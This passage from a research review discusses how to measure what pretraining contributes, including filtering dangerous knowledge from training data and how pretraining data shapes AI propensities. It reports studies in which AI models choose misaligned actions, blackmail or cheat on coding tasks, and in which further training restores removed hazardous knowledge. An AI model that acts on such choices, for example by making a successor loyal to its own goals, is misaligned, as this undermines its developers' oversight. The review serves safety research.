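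However, a low value can mean either that there is nothing to learn or that the network has already learned the task. Donoway and colleagues show that random labels give an expected value of zero. A network that already does the task perfectly also gets zero. The value is therefore informative about transfer only alongside the score that the network reached. It also depends on the learning rate and other training settings, so comparisons need to keep these the same.

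### Bringing out an ability or teaching it

If a model reaches a high score after taking in very little information, pretraining must have supplied most of the ability. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for prompting or brief training that reveals what a model can already do, as opposed to teaching it something new. *Bits That Count* uses excess description length to compare elicitation with teaching. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information to reach comparable performance, and in many cases a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach a large part of its maximum score.

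One example can have such a large effect because it may only need to identify the task, not teach the model how to perform it. If a model assigns equal probability to 1,000 rules and an example fits only one of them, the example removes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, of uncertainty about the rule.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* uses a different unit, the number of trained parameters. The researchers trained randomly chosen parameters in a model and measured how much this closed the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. A logistic (S-shaped) curve fitted the relationship.

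If each parameter takes 16 bits, 100 of them hold 1,600 bits, as much as 200 letters of plain text. That seems far too little to store a skill such as solving science problems, so most of what produced the gain was probably in the untouched parameters. But the gain may not reflect that skill. Donoway and colleagues warn that a model can improve quickly at first by learning the expected format, such as beginning with "The answer is", so they recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer.

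### The same training for every model

Differences in familiarity with a test also distort comparisons between pretrained models. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) examined the growing practice of using knowledge about evaluation tasks when training a model, which they don't regard as cheating because it needn't involve the test questions themselves. Newer models seemed to get higher MMLU scores than older ones from the same pretraining compute, but both groups followed the same scaling law once they adjusted for training on the test task. With this adjustment, accuracy also began to rise at a much smaller scale. Part of the threshold that Du and colleagues saw on MMLU could therefore reflect unfamiliarity with the test rather than missing knowledge.

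Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, propose fine-tuning every model on the same training data for a benchmark before testing it. They tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks, and measured how well pairs of benchmarks agreed on the ranking of the models. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.52 without fine-tuning, according to Zhang, and 0.76 with it, according to a summary of the paper. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on an average of 76% of model pairs without fine-tuning and 88% with it.

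Equal training also made the table of scores "essentially rank one", which means that multiplying one number for each model by one number for each benchmark almost reproduces it. A ranking on one task therefore carries over to others, which helps with choosing a model. However, a model's score on any one of the 24 benchmarks then mostly reflects its general strength, and gives little evidence that pretraining helped with that task in particular. The method also has no from-scratch baseline, so it ranks pretrained models without showing how much any of them gained from pretraining.

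The summary also reports that giving the models equal training restored the link between perplexity and task performance. The 61 models came from various families, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the reversed link that Zeng and colleagues found among variants of a single model.

Many behaviours have no training set to give to every model. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) instead trains each model on one randomly chosen benchmark question, then uses reinforcement learning on the remaining questions. This made the model rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, much more similar. Because the models are tested on the same questions they practised on during reinforcement learning, the results don't show how they would do on new ones.

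### From a benchmark gain to a compute multiplier

When counting examples makes no sense, the horizontal axis can be pretraining compute instead. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, wanted to know how much useful information pretraining leaves behind in its data. They pretrained models at five compute budgets, then let them search the pretraining datasets while answering MMLU questions. To express the gain as compute, they fitted a curve to the scores of the models without search:

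y = 0.25 + 0.6907 / (1 + e^(−0.7968 · (log₁₀ x − log₁₀ 2.48 × 10²²)))

Here x is the number of arithmetic operations used in pretraining, 0.25 is the score from guessing, and the curve levels off at 0.9407, the assumed maximum. For each model, they then found the x at which the curve reaches the model's score with search, and divided it by the model's pretraining compute. The largest model scored 0.8186 with search. The curve reaches that score at 2.11 × 10²⁴ operations, 2.88 times the 7.34 × 10²³ used to pretrain the model.

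The average multiplier was 4.86. The last column of the table was recalculated by reading both scores off the fitted curve instead of dividing by the compute actually used.

| Pretraining compute | MMLU without search | MMLU with search | Published multiplier | Both scores read off the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.64 × 10²¹ | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.28 | 7.8 |
| 1.90 × 10²² | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.17 | 4.9 |
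| 7.04 × 10²² | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.74 | 4.3 |
| 1.74 × 10²³ | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.23 | 4.0 |
| 7.34 × 10²³ | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.88 | 3.9 |

Fang and colleagues take the rise from 5.28 to 7.17 as a sign that search works better with a better model. This rise and most of the final drop disappear in the recalculation, because the models' own scores lie up to about two points from the fitted curve and a gap of that size changes the multiplier greatly. Both methods give an average of about 5, but the trend with scale is much less certain. The value for the largest model also relies on extrapolating the curve to nearly three times the compute of any model in the experiment.

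The multiplier also depends on the mix of questions. Fang and colleagues fitted separate curves for different subjects and got an average multiplier of 2.52 for the humanities, 6.16 for science and mathematics, and 9.27 for the miscellaneous category. A multiplier measured on a whole benchmark is therefore a poor estimate of the multiplier for a particular skill within it. The multiplier counts only pretraining compute and leaves out the compute used for searching.

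### Two thresholds, two winners

Suppose a company wants a model that sorts customer complaints. It has two pretrained models, A and B, and a baseline of the same size trained from scratch. The scores here are made up, and each is the percentage of complaints a model sorts correctly.

| Labelled complaints | From scratch | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52 | 70 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 76 | 70 |
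| 10,000 | 70 | 80 | 85 |
| 100,000 | 85 | 85 | 90 |

At a threshold of 70%, the baseline needs 10,000 complaints, A needs 100 and B needs 1,000. Pretraining multiplied the effective data by 100 for A and by 10 for B, so A transfers more. At 85%, the baseline and A both need 100,000 complaints, while B needs 10,000. Pretraining therefore reduced the number needed by 90,000 for B and not at all for A. At 90%, B has no multiplier because the baseline never reaches that threshold.

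Le Scao and Rush's average favours B, but averaging the logarithms of the counts favours A. Between 70% and 85% accuracy, with straight lines between the points, pretraining saves about 35,000 complaints on average for A and 49,500 for B. Averaging the logarithms gives a multiplier of about 12 for A and 10 for B. Averages of raw counts depend mostly on the top of the curve, where each further point of accuracy takes tens of thousands of examples.

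A report of behavioural transfer must therefore give the threshold and the reason for choosing it. Whitney and colleagues suggest basing the threshold on the product's design, for example a detector that must be right 80% of the time. If the company can tolerate misrouting 30% of complaints, A is the better choice, and it needs only 100 labels. When the intended use doesn't determine a threshold, the full learning curves are more informative than any single number taken from them.

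The multiplier depends on the reference as well as the threshold. If A were the reference instead of the from-scratch network, B's multiplier at 70% would be 0.1, because B needs ten times as many complaints as A. Readers also need to know whether the result is a difference or a ratio, and the size of the largest dataset, so that they can tell a measured count from a lower bound.

The report should also give the spread between runs. Model A's score rises by only 4 points between 1,000 and 10,000 complaints, so a 2-point error in that range changes the number of complaints it appears to need by a factor of about 3. The report should also describe the fine-tuning method and the scoring rule, including whether an answer in the wrong format counts as wrong. The result might read: "To sort 70% of complaints correctly, model A needed 100 labelled examples with full fine-tuning, and a network of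 the same size trained from scratch needed 10,000 (median of five runs, at most 100,000 examples, only the category name scored)."

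## Do these measures track dangerous knowledge and skills?

Another way to test transfer is to leave a subject out of the pretraining data. A network trained without medical articles still predicts medical text better than an untrained one, because it has learned grammar, ordinary vocabulary and neighbouring subjects such as biology from the remaining data. This test measures how much of the missing target data the other data can replace, whereas the Python experiments measured how much target data pretraining was worth.

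Safety researchers care about this question because some knowledge has both good and harmful uses. For example, knowing how to make a vaccine overlaps with knowing how to make a biological weapon. Some developers therefore remove text on such subjects from their pretraining data. This filtering works only if the model can't learn the same things from the remaining text, so a good measure of transfer should predict how well a filter will work.

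Some medical words will still get through any filter, because they also turn up in news stories and recipes. The network's remaining medical knowledge is then a mixture of transfer from other subjects and direct learning from the text the filter missed. The Python hidden in the 2021 English text creates the same ambiguity.

### Compute ratio and slowdown

Two studies from 2026 convert the loss on a removed subject into an amount of training compute. They find C_match, the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the filtered model's loss, and compare it with a reference amount, C_ref:

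compute ratio = C_match / C_ref

slowdown = C_ref / C_match

A compute ratio of 0.5, or a slowdown of 2, means the filtered model predicts text on the subject only as well as an unfiltered model with half the compute. Unlike the from-scratch baseline in the Python experiments, the unfiltered model trains on everything, including the subject, so the ratio doesn't translate directly into an amount of medical text.

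Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, calculated C_match from the final losses of models of many sizes. Each model was compute-optimal, meaning its size and amount of data were balanced to give the lowest loss for the compute. They plotted the unfiltered models' losses against compute on logarithmic axes, joined the points with straight lines, and took C_match as the compute at which the line reached the filtered model's loss. C_ref is the filtered model's own compute.

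Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, used the learning curve of a single model size instead. They tested an unfiltered model about 100 times during its training and fitted

L(s) = A · (s + s₀)^(−α)

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are fitted constants. Solving for s gives the number of steps at which the unfiltered model reached a loss ℓ:

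s = (A/ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀

For C_ref, they put the unfiltered model's own final loss into the same formula, so that errors in the fit largely cancel.

The two methods can give different slowdowns for the same loss. In a made-up example, suppose the excess loss (the loss above its floor) is (N₀/N)^0.3 + (D₀/D)^0.3, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of data. The full unfiltered model has N = N₀ and D = D₀, so its excess loss is 2.

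| Filtered model's excess loss | Slowdown from many model sizes | Slowdown from one learning curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 15 | 10 |
| 4 | 102 | 39 |

The first method shrinks the model and the data together, while the second only stops training a large model early. A small model reaches a poor loss with less compute than a large one, so the first method gives the larger slowdown. The second method's learning curve takes less compute but covers a shorter range. With 100 evenly spaced tests, the first test comes after about 1% of training, so any slowdown above 100x would have to be extrapolated.

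### Medicine as a stand-in

Rathi and Radford did not have the resources to train models large enough to have dangerous capabilities, so they instead tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They trained transformers with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and used a small classifier to label which parts of the text were medical.

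They compared three ways of using the classifier's decisions. Document filtering drops every page classified as medical. Loss masking leaves medical tokens in place but doesn't train the model to predict them. Token removal also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

Filtering by token makes sense because medical content is scattered across documents. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in them were medical. Document filtering therefore discards a lot of harmless text and still leaves many medical passages in the data. When Rathi and Radford varied how much text they removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens, token filtering raised the loss on biology less than document filtering did for any given loss on medicine.

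For the largest models, token removal gave a slowdown of more than 7,000 on medical text, compared with about 30 for document filtering.

After being trained to answer questions, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, one from Indian entrance exams and one from the US licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but had no effect on scores in other sciences or in subjects outside science.

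The models also wrote answers to common health questions, and another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded them. When asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food. The model trained with loss masking answered that bullying, peer pressure and social media can contribute to botulism. According to the paper's text, token filtering made answers 4 times less relevant and coherent and 10 times less correct, while the caption to its graph gives factors of 3 and up to 20. Document filtering lowered answer quality less. All the models did about equally well on ordinary requests.

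### Is the slowdown of 7,000 a measurement?

The 7,000-fold slowdown probably relies on extrapolation. In compute-optimal training, data grows in proportion to model size, so compute grows as the square of model size. The largest model has about 29.5 times as many parameters as the smallest, so it takes about 870 times as much compute to train. An unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the largest model's compute would have about 22 million parameters, far fewer than the smallest model in the series.

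Rathi and Radford describe their method as interpolation, but a value of 7,000 seems to require extending the curve by a further factor of 8. The paper lists a 13-million-parameter network, which would be small enough for interpolation, but describes using it only in a deliberately weak classifier. The range also depends on which parameters one counts. Those that encode the vocabulary make up about three-quarters of the smallest model, and leaving them out could widen the range to several thousandfold. However, Rathi and Radford give the range as two orders of magnitude in compute, which fits the narrower range better.

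The extrapolation affects the size of the slowdown much more than the conclusion. The slowdown is about 4,900-fold if the true curve below the smallest model is a fifth steeper than the extended line, and about 12,000-fold if it is a fifth shallower. As long as the filtered model predicts medical text worse than the smallest unfiltered model, the slowdown is at least 870-fold.

The choice of test text probably matters more. Rathi and Radford removed unrelated tokens from their medical test articles with the same labelling method that supplied their classifier's training examples, so the loss depends mostly on the kinds of words the filter targets. Token removal and loss masking also directly affect how well a model predicts those words, whatever else it has learned about medicine. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that loss favours masking for this reason, which is why they added the exams and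 the written answers.

### Why the gap grows with scale

In both studies, filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones as they grew. This doesn't mean that larger filtered models know less about the subject. Suppose the loss of unfiltered models is K · C^(−a) and that of filtered models is K′ · C^(−a′), where C is compute and a′ is smaller than a. Setting the losses equal gives

C_match = (K/K′)^(1/a) · C^(a′/a)

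slowdown = (K′/K)^(1/a) · C^(1 − a′/a)

If a′ is half of a, then 870 times as much compute makes the slowdown about 30 times larger. But C_match, the compute an unfiltered model needs to predict the subject equally well, also grows about 30-fold, so the larger filtered model still predicts the subject better than the smaller one. Roland and colleagues warn that in their own results, bigger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A developer who wants to keep a model below some level of dangerous knowledge should therefore measure the absolute level, because it can rise even as the slowdown grows.

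Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, on about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added 1% more text on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. The general data included other scientific papers prepared in the same way, so that a filtered model would not do badly just because it had never seen the format.

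The filtered models in the scaling comparison were trained on virology but not on the other three subjects. As the models grew, their compute ratios on general text and virology stayed steady, while their ratio on the removed subjects fell. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models improve on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which they can do from other text. They think larger models have already learned this, so more of their improvement comes from knowledge specific to the subject. The trend is less certain at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, the largest sizes, because the researchers trained only one model of each kind at those sizes.

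The study mainly aimed to find a substitute for filtering that needs less compute. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), gives the network a small extra module for each sensitive subject. For example, virology text always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared parameters. Deleting the module after training then removes much of the network's knowledge of virology. GRAM closely matched filtering at every size and used a fifth of the compute needed to train five separate filtered models. However, it is a less clean test of transfer than filtering because the shared parameters are also trained directly on some of the virology text.

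### Thirty-fold or less than two-fold?

The slowdowns in this study can be far smaller than Rathi and Radford's. In one comparison at 200 million parameters, Roland and colleagues trained a base model on general data alone and added each subject through a removable adapter. When they switched off the adapters for the removed subjects, the compute ratio on those subjects was 0.61, a 1.6-fold slowdown.

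The amount of text removed is one likely reason for the difference. Each sensitive subject made up only 0.25% of Roland and colleagues' data, so even the unfiltered model had little chance to learn it. Medicine made up a much larger share of Rathi and Radford's data.

The choice of tokens used to compute the loss may matter just as much. Roland and colleagues averaged the loss over whole papers, in which most words have little to do with the subject. When they looked at individual sentences, removing a subject raised the loss mainly on specialised terms, such as "fission" and "latency", and hardly at all on ordinary words.

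A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose filtering raises the loss on specialised terms from 4 nats to 6, and these terms make up a tenth of a paper whose average loss is 2.5. The average over the whole paper rises only to 2.7. If loss falls as compute to the power −0.1 in both cases, the slowdown is

(6/4)^10 ≈ 58 for the specialised terms

(2.7/2.5)^10 ≈ 2.2 for the whole paper

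The same model can therefore have a slowdown of 58 or 2.2. Both numbers are correct, but someone comparing two filters needs to use the same test text, baseline method and model size for both.

### How much further training filtered models withstood

People who can download a model can also train it further, so a safeguard may need to withstand further training. As in the elicitation experiments, the amount of training needed to bring out an ability also indicates how much of it the model already had.

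Roland and colleagues therefore measured the compute ratio again after further training each model on a small, fixed amount of text about the removed topics. They first did this with 26-million-parameter models trained on children's stories sorted by topic. The further training used about 33,000 tokens per topic.

| Method | Compute ratio on removed topics | After further training |
|---|---|---|
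| Data filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM, with modules deleted | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 |

MaxEnt is an unlearning method, which tries to remove knowledge that a model has already learned. Its ratio returned almost to 1, which suggests MaxEnt had mostly suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it. The filtered model closed only part of the gap.

In the scaling experiment, each model received about 0.5 million tokens per removed subject. The smallest models recovered much of what they lacked, while the larger ones stayed closer to their original ratio. Part of this trend comes from giving every model the same amount of text. By the proportions given in the paper, 0.5 million tokens is about 22% of the text on one subject in the smallest unfiltered model's data, but only 0.2% for the largest. The result is still relevant to an attacker with little data, because their supply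 doesn't grow with the model. Roland and colleagues expect that someone with much more data or compute could restore part of the ability even in filtered models.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested resistance to much longer training. They removed documents related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter used only a list of keywords and removed 8% to 9% of documents. A weaker filter also ran a classifier on the documents flagged in the last stage of training and let about half of them back in. The team measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a harmless proxy for knowledge useful in making biological weapons.

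The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, about 600 times the amount per subject in Roland and colleagues' scaling experiment. According to O'Brien and colleagues, this resistance was more than ten times that of the best existing safeguards added after pretraining, with no loss of unrelated abilities. Overcoming the filtering therefore takes much more training than overcoming other safeguards, but still much less than training a new model, since 300 million tokens is less than 0.1% of the original training data.

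### From loss to a hazardous skill

A high loss on a subject doesn't establish that a model lacks knowledge of it. Rathi and Radford also tested RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject. The RMU model started with about three times the medical loss of the model trained with token removal. Yet at 1.8 billion parameters, it needed 13 times fewer tokens of further training than the token-removal model to match the unfiltered model, and most of its excess loss disappeared almost immediately. RMU had made the model bad at predicting medical text without removing much of its medical knowledge.

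For filtered models, the evidence that knowledge is missing is stronger because several measures point the same way.

| Measure | Document filtering | Token removal |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown on medical text | About 30 | More than 7,000 |
| Two medical exams | Near chance | Near chance |
| Written health answers | Somewhat worse | Much worse |
| Further training needed, compared with RMU | 1.5 times as much | 13 times as much |

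Loss, written answers and further training all indicate that token filtering removed more knowledge than document filtering. The exam results only partly match this. Token filtering gave lower scores on the US licensing exam and on the medical questions in MMLU, but both methods scored near chance on the Indian exam. An exam can't measure further reductions in knowledge once scores are close to guessing. The two methods differ about 230-fold in slowdown, but no other measure shows a difference of similar size, and in further training they differ by a factor of only about 9.

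It is harder to tell whether loss also tracks dangerous skill. Carrying out a hazardous task might require someone to choose a method, notice an error or adapt a procedure to the equipment at hand. The average loss on research papers gives little weight to the few tokens on which such decisions depend. WMDP-Bio is more relevant to hazardous tasks than general medical text is, but it still tests whether a model can recognise correct answers. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model only until it got about half of these questions right, when guessing would get a quarter. A filter could therefore lower the score by only about 25 percentage points before the model did no better than guessing.

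None of the three studies tested models on real hazardous tasks. The largest model they used had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Roland and colleagues measured only loss, which they say may not give a complete picture. They also did not study how later training on instructions or human feedback would interact with the missing knowledge.

The compute ratio also leaves out information that a person supplies to the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use such information, for example from a search tool. A filtered model can therefore score at chance by itself but still help someone who already has the right documents. How much it helps depends on its general ability to read and reason, which filtering tries to preserve.

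### Objections to filtering

Some critics worry that a model needs to know about a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. Earlier studies support this for toxic language, where models trained on less of it were worse at recognising it. Rathi and Radford therefore trained their models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

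Their explanation is that token removal makes the task easy, because the model only has to separate words it has learned from words it hasn't. Toxic language is different, since the same words also occur in harmless sentences. In a further test that fits this explanation, models trained with token filtering could tell medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered model, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore probably train such a model to refuse the whole subject, but would find it harder to allow some parts of it and refuse others.

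Another common criticism is that good labels are hard to get. When Rathi and Radford added errors to their classifier's decisions, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They could make up for a poor classifier by removing more text, but this also hurt performance on everything else. Filtering was also about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training.

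Missing labels cause a similar problem. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of their data and treated the unlabelled text as general, as a developer using a filter would have to. The filtered model's compute ratio on the removed subjects was then 0.85, close to that of an unfiltered model. GRAM reached 0.60 with the same labels. GRAM updates every part of the network on unlabelled text. Roland and colleagues think that a module already specialising in a subject absorbs most of what the network learns from unlabelled text on that subject, but they have not tested this explanation directly.

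Filtering also takes knowledge away from people with good reasons to use it. Anthropic, the AI company that collaborated on GRAM, calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because each filtered model has one fixed set of capabilities. A vetted biosecurity laboratory would need a separate model trained on virology. GRAM could serve both the public and the laboratory from a single training run, but Anthropic has not used it in any of its production models and isn't sure it will. Rathi and Radford suggest releasing a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. They expect the developer could make the fully capable model by training the filtered one on the missing material, at a reasonable cost. Neither approach helps where useful and dangerous knowledge overlap so much that no filter or module can separate them.

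Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models got larger, but they warn that the trend could reverse if models become capable enough to learn a dangerous skill from the few passages a filter misses, or from a handful of examples in a prompt. They argue that filtering would still be useful then, because a model that has to work out the missing knowledge step by step gives monitoring software more to detect. This benefit depends on someone monitoring the model, which a developer can't ensure once people have downloaded it. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering complemented a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of harmful text, but none of the defences they tested withstood attacks that both trained the model further and supplied it with information.

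## Do they track what a model tends to do?

Effective data transferred works poorly for propensities, partly because a refusal rate can rise and then fall during training. Researchers therefore usually measure a propensity directly. They pretrain two models that differ only in part of their data, give both the same later training and compare how often each shows the behaviour.

### Why counting examples fails

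Researchers measuring transfer to Python can use Python code as the target data, but nobody agrees on which texts would be the target data for honesty, or for accepting being shut down. Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran into this problem in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They tested models on deception and power-seeking, but the safety examples in their later training mostly concerned toxic language and dangerous requests. Their best-behaved models became slightly worse during that training. It would make no sense to express the effect of pretraining as a number of these examples, because they did not teach the behaviour that the tests measured.

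A few examples can also switch a behaviour without teaching anything new. Suppose a pretrained model can continue a conversation either as an assistant that refuses dangerous requests or as one that complies. If fine-tuning works like Bayesian updating, then

odds of refusing after n examples = (odds before) · r^n

where r is how many times likelier each example is to come from the refusing assistant. With r = 5, a model that starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 needs five examples before refusal becomes the likelier response. A model that starts at 1 to 1,000,000 needs nine. A thousandfold difference in tendency is therefore worth only four examples. Real fine-tuning is messier, but the illustration shows how a count of examples can hide a large difference between two pretrained models.

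*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a case of fast switching. The researchers trained models to misbehave, trained them back to good behaviour and then exposed them to the harmful data again. The misbehaviour returned in full within a few steps. The checkpoints chosen for the last stage had behaviour scores close to the original model's, so the scores were of little use for predicting how easily the misbehaviour would return.

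### Toxic text and personal information

In an early experiment, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) added human preferences to pretraining itself. For *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, they trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. In their most successful method, conditional training, an automatic scorer rated every sentence, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it without changing the text itself. To get a response, they started the model with the "good" marker.

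The toxicity score is the average probability, according to a classifier, that a sample of the model's writing is toxic. It was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, about 13 times lower.

The paper also tests adding the labels only in the last half or roughly the last tenth of training. For personal information, such as email addresses and phone numbers, the score was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels in the last half and 0.0023 with labels in the last tenth. By these scores, labelling throughout was 1.8 times as effective as labelling only the last tenth, though the paper describes it as two to three times as effective. When another language model searched for prompts that draw out personal information, the model with labels throughout took ten rounds to become as leaky as the late-labelled one was after one, and its score was still rising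 when the search ended.

This comparison varies the amount of labelled data as well as its timing, since the model with labels throughout training saw about ten times as many labelled tokens as the model with labels only in the last tenth. Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment depends closely on the quantity of feedback. A test of timing alone would place the same number of labelled tokens at different points in training. The same classifier labelled the training data and scored the results, so some of the improvement may be specific to that classifier. The researchers fine-tuned the conditionally trained models further but measured their language understanding, not their toxicity, so the experiment doesn't show whether low toxicity survives later training.

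### Complying with harmful requests

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did test this. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and used a classifier to rate 600 billion tokens of web text for harmfulness. They rewrote moderately harmful text to explain the harm, producing over 100 billion tokens, and turned the worst text into dialogues with refusals and moral lessons. They also inserted a warning tag into unsafe passages.

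Their measure was the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts with which a model complies.

| Stage | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 44% | 11% |
| After safety tuning | Near zero | Near zero |
| After further training on school mathematics | 38.8% | 8.4% |

The gap between the models disappeared after safety tuning but reappeared after training on mathematics problems. Someone who tested them only after safety tuning would have concluded that the pretraining data made no difference.

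The rows are not exactly comparable, because the first uses unfinished texts to complete and the others use requests. The paper also says that mathematics training nearly quadrupled the ordinary model's rate, which would put the rate before that training at about 10%, not near zero.

The later training also differed slightly, since models pretrained with the warning tag were given it again in a small share of their tuning examples. That alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because an ordinary model given the tag only during tuning still complied with about 30% of requests after the mathematics training. Without any tags, the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons together lowered the rate from 38.8% to 20.0%.

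A low attack success rate is of little use if the model also refuses reasonable requests. Safety pretraining did not increase refusals on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, although the paper's introduction mentions a modest downside. A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), varied when the safety data was added during a 600-billion-token run. Starting earlier caused no obvious loss of capability.

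### Stories about good and bad AI

Pretraining data contains many descriptions of AI systems, from science fiction to research on deceptive models. If a model learns from them how an "AI assistant" is likely to act, it may act that way itself. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment when the behaviour goes against what the model's developers intend.

Tice and colleagues tested the idea on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems choose either a good or a bad action in high-stakes situations. For another, they removed most text about AI, replacing about 9% of the documents. They then gave every model the same post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. It used 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse responses.

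The test had 2,671 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, an AI system designing its successor can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the current system's own goals. The table gives the share of questions on which the model chose the misaligned option.

| Pretraining data | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
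| Ordinary | 44.7% | 33.5% |
| Most text about AI removed | 30.9% | 27.7% |
| Misaligned AI, throughout | 50.8% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned AI, only at the end | 73.5% | 42.6% |
| Aligned AI, throughout | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| Aligned AI, only at the end | 0.9% | 9.4% |

"At the end" means an extra billion tokens after the rest of pretraining, half of them from synthetic documents. The last column comes from tests that began by telling the model it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Without that instruction, the rates after post-training were higher, but most of the differences remained.

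The model trained on documents about misaligned AI throughout pretraining behaved worse than the ordinary model before post-training and better afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. But models given such documents only late in training still behaved worse than the ordinary model after post-training.

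The rate before post-training is therefore a rough guide to the rate afterwards. Across the 11 variants the researchers trained, the rank correlation between the two is 0.79. Nearly all of that correlation comes from the difference between models trained on documents about aligned AI and the rest. Among the six models trained on those documents, the correlation is −0.14, so the rate before post-training does not help in choosing between them.

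The size of the effect is hard to interpret. A model that picks at random chooses the misaligned option half the time, so rates of 44.7% and 50.8% may indicate hardly any tendency. The ordinary model was also the most likely to favour an option because of its position. The researchers had generated about 2,800 documents of each kind per question, so the models could have learned the expected answers. But on 1,503 other questions with no matching documents, aligned documents throughout pretraining still lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, while misaligned documents throughout left it at 40%. General stories with friendly AI characters worked much less well than documents about situations like those in the test.

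### A test at OpenAI

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), a larger experiment, found that the effect did not reach far beyond such questions. Researchers trained a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents. One version got the aligned documents, another got the misaligned ones, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through the same reasoning training, which included reinforcement learning on mathematics and code but no safety training.

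The three models ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, though with smaller differences. In chat tests of deception, harmful advice and other behaviours, the aligned and misaligned models mostly scored about the same, but the aligned model did better on a test of blackmail and the misaligned model did better on a test of concern for human well-being. On tests that involved carrying out tasks, such as coding problems that the model could pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

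This is good evidence that answers to multiple-choice questions don't predict behaviour in more realistic settings. It's weaker evidence against training on aligned documents in general. OpenAI notes that 340 million tokens may be too few, and that documents placed earlier in training might have a more lasting effect. The experiment also didn't include safety training, so it couldn't show whether such documents make safety training work better.

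Both versions trained on the documents scored at least as well as the third on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that training on text about alignment, in either direction, may make the subject more prominent for the model. A fourth version trained on 340 million tokens about something else would have shown whether the extra training alone could account for the scores.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks post-training influences a model's alignment much more than pretraining does. OpenAI's results fit this view, since reinforcement learning changed the chat scores more than the choice of documents did. Maini and colleagues' results fit it less well, because safety tuning hid differences from pretraining that later returned.

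### Can pretraining data be too clean?

Removing toxic text from pretraining data makes a model less toxic by default but can make its remaining toxicity harder to control. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) tested this by adding text from 4chan, a web forum known for abusive posts, to the data used to pretrain fairly small models.

| Pretraining data and control method | First toxicity score | Second toxicity score |
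|---|---|---|
| Clean, no control | 41.4 | 31.2 |
| 10% toxic, no control | 49.5 | 46.1 |
| 10% toxic, with prompting | 29.1 | 24.8 |
| 10% toxic, with weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 |

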